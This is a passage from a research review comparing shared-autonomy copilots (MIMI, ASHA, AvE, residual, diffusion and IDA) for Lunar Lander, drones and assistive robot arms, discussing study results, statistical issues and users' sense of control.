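People noticed that MIMI got better, but they did not report significantly more control. MIMI began with five random angles, so their reports may have averaged good and bad mappings.

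It is unclear why the score worked so well here. If the cursor exactly follows the rotated command, the command can be inferred from the movement at every angle, except at the edge of the screen. An exact one-step score would then differ between angles only because of the edges and the variety of commands people gave. One possible explanation is that the estimator was trained only briefly. The cursor moves very little in one step, and a network may learn to use the cursor's position before it learns to use this small change. When people travel straight to the target, the direction of the command can be predicted from position alone, so a rough estimate would favour the first term of the objective and restore the penalty on noise. Training the network for longer would test this explanation. If the correlation fell, part of the method's success would be due to an imprecise estimate.

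### Landing with finger gestures

The hardest test was Lunar Lander, with a webcam tracking the player's hand. The command consisted of the four distances from the tip of the thumb to the other fingertips. MIMI had to turn these into two numbers, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters, which gave it eight weights to tune. A random mapping might require painful hand positions or never fire the side thrusters.

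After 200 games, or 20 mappings, the player could manoeuvre the craft, usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed between the flags. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and curling all the fingers slightly fired the main engine. The left thruster fired only together with the main engine, which a designer would probably have treated as a fault. The player coped by alternating between that combination and the right thruster, which kept the craft level on the way down.

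The only player was the study's first author, who repeated the training three times. An expert who knows what the software measures can help it, even unintentionally, by giving clear, varied commands. The player was also practising throughout, and the experiment had no comparison with 200 games on a fixed or hand-designed mapping, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from MIMI. The experiment shows that the search can work with eight weights and an unfamiliar kind of command, but a beginner might not get as far.

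### When the hand is noisy

People who can't use a mouse or a joystick have the most to gain from a method like this, and their commands may be noisy for reasons unrelated to the mapping. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024) lists spasticity, tremor, fatigue and stress among the causes.

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) separates two sources of error that MIMI cannot distinguish. Its example is a sip-and-puff switch, a tube that a person operates by breathing. A user may forget that a hard puff changes the control mode, which is confusion about the mapping. Or the user may intend a soft puff and blow too hard, which is a physical slip. A better mapping can fix the confusion but may not prevent the slip.

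Physical noise would do limited harm if it were the same under every mapping. It would lower all the scores without changing their order, though the software would need more games to detect the differences. Fatigue is a bigger problem because it builds up during a session and could make the mappings tried last look worse than they are.

Tremor could mislead the search more directly. Suppose a person deliberately pushes left or right while a tremor adds a random push up or down, and each carries one bit. A mapping that passes on both pushes makes the cursor shake, but it scores 2 bits on the one-step measure because the cursor's movement reveals the whole command. A mapping that ignores the vertical push keeps the cursor steady but scores only 1 bit, so MIMI would select the shaky mapping. Measuring over a longer horizon should help, because random pushes tend to cancel out over time and deliberate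 ones do not.

Some evidence suggests that the basic assumption also holds, though more weakly, for people with spinal cord injuries. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) had 8 people with such injuries and 12 without steer a robot arm with a joystick, a head-operated switch and a sip-and-puff switch. Both groups found tasks harder when their commands were less smooth, with a correlation of −0.37 in the injured group and −0.48 in the other. Difficulty also rose with the number of switches between control modes, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.49. Smoothness is not the same as low entropy, and this was a small pilot study, but the results give some reason to try MIMI with injured users and to expect slower progress.

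The alternative is to measure a person's errors beforehand. To measure confusion, Gopinath and colleagues show users an action and ask which command produces it. To measure slips, they name a command and ask users to give it. Their software used the results to correct or block commands that were probably unintended, which reduced completion times and frustration in a study of 10 people. But the tests take time and questions, which MIMI is meant to avoid, and the questions can mislead. When Nejati Javaremi and colleagues used a similar procedure with two people who had spinal cord injuries, the tests differed so much from real use that they caused confusion. The assistance still prevented every collision in later trials, although both participants found the robot obstructive.

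### Is ASHA an empowerment method?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls ASHA and MIMI "empowerment-like" and criticises both for looking only one time step ahead. This is partly right for MIMI, which looks one step ahead by default but used the end of the episode for two of the old data sets. The criticism does not apply to ASHA, which maximises neither empowerment nor mutual information.

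ASHA learns to interpret a user's eye movements from a button the user presses after each attempt to report success or failure. Before the user is involved, a simulated arm practises tasks such as flipping switches, with a designer's reward for each, and learns a compact code for its useful behaviours. The software then learns which of these behaviours match which eye movements. When an attempt succeeds, it works out what the trained arm would have done if it had known the goal from the start, and learns to respond to the user's gaze in that way. It applies the same correction to the failed attempts just before, assuming the user had the same goal.

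The only information-theoretic term in ASHA's objective limits information rather than maximising it. It penalises the code for holding more information than the task needs, to keep the software from inferring irrelevant details from the user's gaze.

Chen and colleagues tested ASHA with 12 people. Most succeeded more often with it than with an interface that stopped learning after an initial calibration, and the average gain was significant for both the switch and the bottle task. With simulated users, success rose from 50 to 83 percent on the switches and from 53 to 79 percent on the bottles. Without the practice phase, when the software had to learn everything during use, it never succeeded. These results are evidence for practising on known tasks and learning from explicit feedback, neither of which MIMI uses.

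## Other copilots tested on the same game

Researchers have tested at least four other copilots with people playing Lunar Lander. None of them uses empowerment or receives the pilot's landing site. Players landed in 30 to 92 percent of games with these copilots, compared with 33 percent with AvE. We can't tell from these figures which copilot is best because each team changed the game differently, but the results do show that a copilot can help people a great deal without empowerment.

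### The 2018 copilot, in the game and on a drone

The oldest of the four copilots, which Du and colleagues built on, rejects low-value commands and executes the remaining command closest to the pilot's. Reddy and colleagues trained it without a pilot, then fine-tuned it on each player's games. Their 12 players had 20 practice games before flying alone and with the copilot. The landing rates appear only in a graph, but Schaff and Walter put the players' success at 30 to 80 percent. Players followed a winding path with sudden drops when flying alone but came down smoothly with the copilot, partly because the pair could switch between commands faster than a person can.

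Reddy's team also had four people fly a real quadrotor using only the view from its camera. On each flight, the pilot had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. The copilot received the position of the pad but not the choice of object. The team had trained it in a simulation that treated the drone as a single point, with no wind or sensor error. After two practice flights, each person flew 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot.

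People rarely reached the pad alone but consistently reached it with the copilot. The improvement was significant (p < 0.01), though the researchers call the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were only four participants. People usually turned the drone towards the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad. The settings encouraged taking turns more than blending commands, because the copilot executed every command the person gave and took full control whenever they gave none.

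### Small corrections to the pilot's command

Schaff and Walter built a copilot that adds a correction to the pilot's command. If the pilot sets the main engine to 0.2 while the craft is falling fast, the copilot might add 0.5, and the craft receives 0.7. Training makes the corrections as small as possible while keeping the copilot's expected reward above a threshold. When the reward falls below that threshold, training gives it more weight relative to the size of the corrections.

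That reward penalises crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight, but contains nothing about the flags. This makes the copilot close to the plain stabiliser that was missing from the AvE user study.

Sixteen people played 20 games with this copilot and 20 with a placebo that passed on their commands unchanged, without knowing which was which. They landed about 90 percent of the time with the real copilot, and every player did significantly better with it than with the placebo. So a copilot that discourages speed and tilt can be enough for most landings, at least in this version of the game. This strengthens the suspicion that AvE's bonus helped mainly by steadying the craft.

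The pilots used in training were programs that imitated nine beginners, and they crashed in 99.6 percent of games. The copilot cut the crash rate to 1.5 percent, but they still landed only 0.3 percent of the time. Real players landed about 300 times as often with the same copilot, so the simulated landing rate was a poor guide to its usefulness. The players must have supplied the direction that the imitators could not.

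The copilot also helped, without further training, when players had to fly to a point in the air instead of landing, and all 16 improved significantly. According to the general argument for AvE, a copilot should be able to help with goals that never appeared in training, but Du and colleagues trained and tested their lander copilot only on landing.

Results were weaker with a simulated quadrotor, which another 16 people had to fly to a floating target. Only 7 of them reached it significantly more often with the copilot, although 11 crashed significantly less. Participants often said the copilot overrode them to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time. Evidently, a copilot can hold a craft back too much even without an empowerment bonus.

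### Moving commands towards expert flying

A third approach trains the copilot on recordings of good flights. The copilot learns which commands experts give in each situation and moves the pilot's command towards them. It can't simply average the experts' commands. Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, gives the example of an obstacle that one expert avoids by steering left and another by steering right, so the average of their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

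A diffusion model avoids this problem. During training, the software adds random noise to expert commands, and a neural network learns to remove it. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, apply the same steps to the pilot's command, first making it noisier:

noisy command = √(1 − n) × pilot's command + √n × random noise

The network then removes the noise in small steps, producing a command that an expert might have given. The number n, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the pilot's command remains.

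Suppose experts in some situation set the side thrusters to −0.8 (left) or 0.8 (right) equally often, depending on where they are heading. The pilot chooses 0.3, a hesitant push to the right. If the noise level n is 0.1, an ideal copilot will change this to 0.8 about 80 percent of the time. If n is 0.9, it will do so only 51 percent of the time, so the pilot's choice hardly matters. The copilot needs enough noise to correct mistakes, but too much erases the information about where the pilot wants to go.

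The method trains the copilot without a pilot or a reward, but it requires an expert. As the expert, Yoneda and colleagues trained a program that had access to the landing site's location. They recorded ten million steps of its successful flights and deleted the location from the recordings.

Seventeen people practised for ten games with the copilot and ten without it, then played ten more of each. They landed in 3 of 170 games (1.8 percent) alone and in 55 of 170 (32.4 percent) with the copilot. Crashes and flights off the screen fell from 98 to 61 percent of games.

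It is less clear how much the players contributed. In simulation, a pilot that sent no commands landed correctly in 27 percent of games with this copilot, and the gap between that and the players' 32 percent could easily be due to chance. That pilot crashed in only 19 percent of games, so the players' commands may have caused many of their crashes. The copilot can follow a pilot who gives better directions, since the simulated Noisy pilot landed in 68 percent of games with it and 21 percent without it. Its success rate with the copilot fell to 29 percent when the software replaced the command with pure noise.

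### Stepping in only when every goal would benefit

The copilots described so far can alter any command. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance) uses a diffusion copilot of the kind just described but adds a rule about when it may act. An expert program that is given the landing site supplies an action value for each command. The software executes the copilot's command only if its value is higher than that of the pilot's command for every possible landing site.

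The values in this example are invented:

| Situation | Command | Value if the pilot wants the left pad | Value if the pilot wants the right pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling fast | Pilot: engine off | 2 | 3 |
| Falling fast | Copilot: engine on | 8 | 7 |
| Steady flight | Pilot: left | 9 | 4 |
| Steady flight | Copilot: right | 5 | 8 |

The copilot intervenes in the first situation because firing the engine is better wherever the pilot is going. It doesn't change the pilot's action in the second, since "left" makes sense if the pilot is heading for the left pad.

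The researchers call their method goal-agnostic, but its rule needs a set of goals to check. If the true goal is missing from that set, the software may reject a command that makes sense only for that goal. They tested this risk on a simulated two-joint arm, using made-up goals near the arm's next position. A noisy pilot reached 2.9 targets a minute with the made-up goals, compared with 1.6 without the software and 3.3 when it used the real goals.

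A second weakness is that the action values assume an expert will take over after the current command. A steep descent may be safe for someone who can brake at the last moment but fatal for a beginner. The rule could therefore step in too late for the people who most need help.

The researchers prove that IDA does no worse than the pilot alone when the pilot is near-perfect, and no worse than the copilot alone when the pilot is very poor. The copilot almost never steps in for the first kind of pilot and almost always does for the second, and most people fall between the two.

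Eight beginners each played 90 games alone, 90 with the ordinary diffusion copilot and 90 with IDA:

| | Landed between the flags | Landed elsewhere | Ran out of time | Crashed or left the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8.2% |

The ordinary copilot often prevented a crash but then landed in the wrong place or did not land at all. IDA almost eliminated both problems, but it had more than twice as many crashes. This is clearly worthwhile in the game, though the owner of an expensive drone might prefer a safe landing in the wrong place to a higher risk of crashing.

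Players did significantly better with IDA than with the ordinary copilot (p < 0.01). With eight people, a two-sided test of this kind can give a p-value this low only if all eight did better with IDA. The paper also reports a standard error of 16.8 points for the unaided landing rate, which is impossible, since eight rates that average 14 percent can't have a standard error above about 13. The figure is presumably a standard deviation. If so, players differed a lot when flying alone and much less with IDA, where the standard deviation was 4.9 points.

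The IDA researchers say that AvE typically performs worse than methods that infer the goal, because it doesn't directly help people reach the goal. They did not test AvE, so their experiment neither supports nor refutes this claim.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The landing rates invite a ranking with IDA at the top and AvE near the bottom:

| Copilot | Landing rate alone | Landing rate with a copilot |
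|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (2018) | Shown only in a graph | 30–80% |
| AvE (2020) | Not reported | 17% without the bonus, 33% with it |
| Residual corrections (2020) | Shown only in a graph | About 90% |
| Diffusion (2023) | 1.8% | 32.4% |
| IDA (2024) | 14.0% | 68.2% with the ordinary copilot, 91.7% with IDA |

The two diffusion results show why such a ranking would mean little. Players landed in 32 percent of games with Yoneda and colleagues' copilot and in 68 percent with the IDA researchers' version of the same design. The second team used a lower noise setting, which may explain part of the difference. But its players also did eight times as well as the first team's without a copilot, which no copilot setting can explain.

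Simulated pilots vary in the same way. The Laggy pilot lands unaided 12 percent of the time in the AvE experiment, 21 percent in Yoneda and colleagues' and 61 percent in the IDA researchers', although all three teams set its main probability to 0.85. The programs the teams started from and their versions of the game must have differed considerably.

The studies with people differed in at least these respects:

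| Copilot | Controls | Frames per second | Landing criterion | Copilot's training data | Practice games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Six commands | 50 | At the site, with tougher legs | Games without a pilot, then the player's own | 20 |
| AvE | Six commands | 50, judging by the time limit | Between the flags | 500 games with the Laggy pilot, then the player's own | 25 |
| Residual corrections | Continuous thrust | Not stated | At the site, with standard legs | 100 million steps with imitations of nine beginners | 10–20 alone, then 10–20 with the copilot |
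| Diffusion | Continuous thrust | Not stated | On the pad and at rest | 10 million steps of expert flying | 10 with the copilot, 10 without |
| IDA | Continuous thrust, two joysticks | 50 | Between the flags | 10 million steps of expert flying, plus the expert's action values | None stated |

Some of these differences have obvious effects. Tougher legs turn some crashes into landings. A joystick allows a gentle push where a key allows only full thrust or none. IDA's players had 30 seconds per game and AvE's had 20, which matters when a copilot slows the descent. IDA's players also became very experienced over 270 games. Schaff and Walter acknowledge that their 90 percent is not strictly comparable with the 2018 results, because the controls and legs differed.

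The gains, like the landing rates, are hard to compare because they are measured against different baselines. AvE's 16-point gain is over another copilot, while the diffusion copilot's 31-point gain is over people flying alone. IDA gained 78 points over unaided players but only 24 over the ordinary copilot. The 24-point gain is the most comparable to AvE's, but IDA also used an expert that could see the landing site, and AvE had no such expert.

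### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would have the same people fly with every copilot, in random order, in one version of the game. They would also fly alone and with a plain stabiliser. Each method would get equal tuning and several separate training runs. The results would cover crashes, time-outs, landings in the wrong place and how often each copilot changed a command.

One obstacle is that AvE's copilot chooses among six commands, while the residual and diffusion copilots use continuous thrust. The variance bonus works with either kind of control, since the random simulated flights can also use continuous commands. Researchers could add the bonus to the residual copilot's reward without changing anything else. That reward already encourages slow, upright flight, so any further gain would have to come from more than this steadying. Researchers could also apply IDA's rule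 to an AvE copilot, since the rule works with any copilot that proposes an alternative command.

The best copilot in the game might not be the best choice for another machine, because each copilot has different requirements, and which are easiest to meet depends on the machine. AvE needs a simulator and a signal for success, diffusion needs recordings of good performance, and IDA needs both those recordings and action values.

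### Success and the feeling of control

Success and players' sense of control usually rose together on the lander. Schaff and Walter's 16 players rated the residual copilot as more responsive than the placebo, even though the placebo did exactly what they asked. Yoneda and colleagues found the same when they compared their copilot with no assistance. IDA's players felt more in control with it than with the ordinary diffusion copilot. They also landed more than six times as often with IDA as when they flew alone, yet believed that their inputs affected the craft about as much.

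The result was different when Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot on a real robot arm. Fourteen people used the arm to place a disk on one of two posts while watching a video feed. The copilot raised success from 89 to 100 percent and cut the average time by almost a third, but it did not score better on responsiveness. The researchers think it corrected odd movements so strongly that people felt it did not respect their commands.

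Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied this conflict in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Sense of agency is the feeling that one's actions cause what happens. In the study, 24 people guided a robot arm to an object with a joystick while software mixed in its own command to move straight toward the object. The software's share of the mix was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. After trials at each level, people rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

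Agency ratings fell as the software's share of control rose, while the arm's path became shorter. Across all the trials, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). The level of assistance affected both measures, so the correlation doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly. In some trials with a lot of assistance, the path was nearly ideal and the agency rating was above neutral.

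A possible explanation for these differences is that help increases the feeling of control when people can barely manage alone, and reduces it when they can already manage. Unaided players crashed the lander in most games, so a copilot gave their commands a chance to affect the outcome. People could already guide the arms, so a correction mainly took away some of their control. This is only a conjecture, because the questions differed between studies, but it would mean that tests on Lunar Lander overstate how much any copilot increases the feeling of control. AvE's advantage was uncertain even on this game, because its higher rating for control was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

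Collier and colleagues also propose measuring the angle between the movement a person commands and the one the robot makes, which software could calculate during use. If the person pushes straight ahead and the software's command points 60 degrees to the right, an equal mix moves the arm 30 degrees off the person's course. Larger angles tended to accompany a weaker sense of agency. For a lander with six commands, the equivalent would be the share of commands the copilot changes, which researchers could calculate from recorded games without questioning players.

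People sometimes chose less control than they could have had. In a study by Collier and colleagues, participants used a dial to set the software's share of control. They chose no automation in only 5 percent of trials and nearly full automation in 20 percent. In just over half of trials, the average setting stayed near 50 percent, where the dial started, so many people may have left it there. The software always had the right goal, and people might have trusted it less if it had sometimes headed for the wrong object.

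### What teleoperation research uses now

Recent work on remotely operated robots has continued to use diffusion models. Their main drawback is speed, because they remove noise in many steps. At 50 frames per second, a copilot has 20 milliseconds to respond, and *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 to 19 milliseconds for an ordinary diffusion copilot on Lunar Lander. It adds a second network that produces the final command directly. This network is trained to give the same answer from any two points along the slower model's path, and it takes one or two milliseconds.

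In simulation, the faster copilot raised the Noisy pilot's landing rate from 26 percent to at least 85 percent, while the slower one raised it to 56 percent. The slower copilot did better with a pilot whose commands had only about half the right strength, reaching a landing rate of 93 percent compared with about 80 percent for the faster one.

Sun and colleagues then had ten people use a real robot arm to push pegs into holes with about five millimetres of clearance, while watching through a side camera. They succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts with the copilot and 40 of 60 without it, and the copilot reduced the average time from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds. The evidence for a higher success rate is borderline, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time even if all the attempts were independent. People rated the copilot as more helpful, collaborative and trustworthy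 than direct control, and most preferred it.

For training on this task, two operators recorded 180 demonstrations in an hour. Such methods are probably popular partly because recording an arm at work is often easier than building an accurate simulator of it. Sun and colleagues review earlier research from the 2018 copilot to diffusion models without mentioning AvE. Methods that steer towards a known goal also remain in use, as in Collier and colleagues' study.

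No study seems to have tested an empowerment-trained copilot with people on a physical robot. The 2026 work by Heitzig and Potham and by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues involved no human participants. Researchers have tested an empowerment-trained assistant in an 18-person study, but it helped people write code and did not share the controls of a machine.
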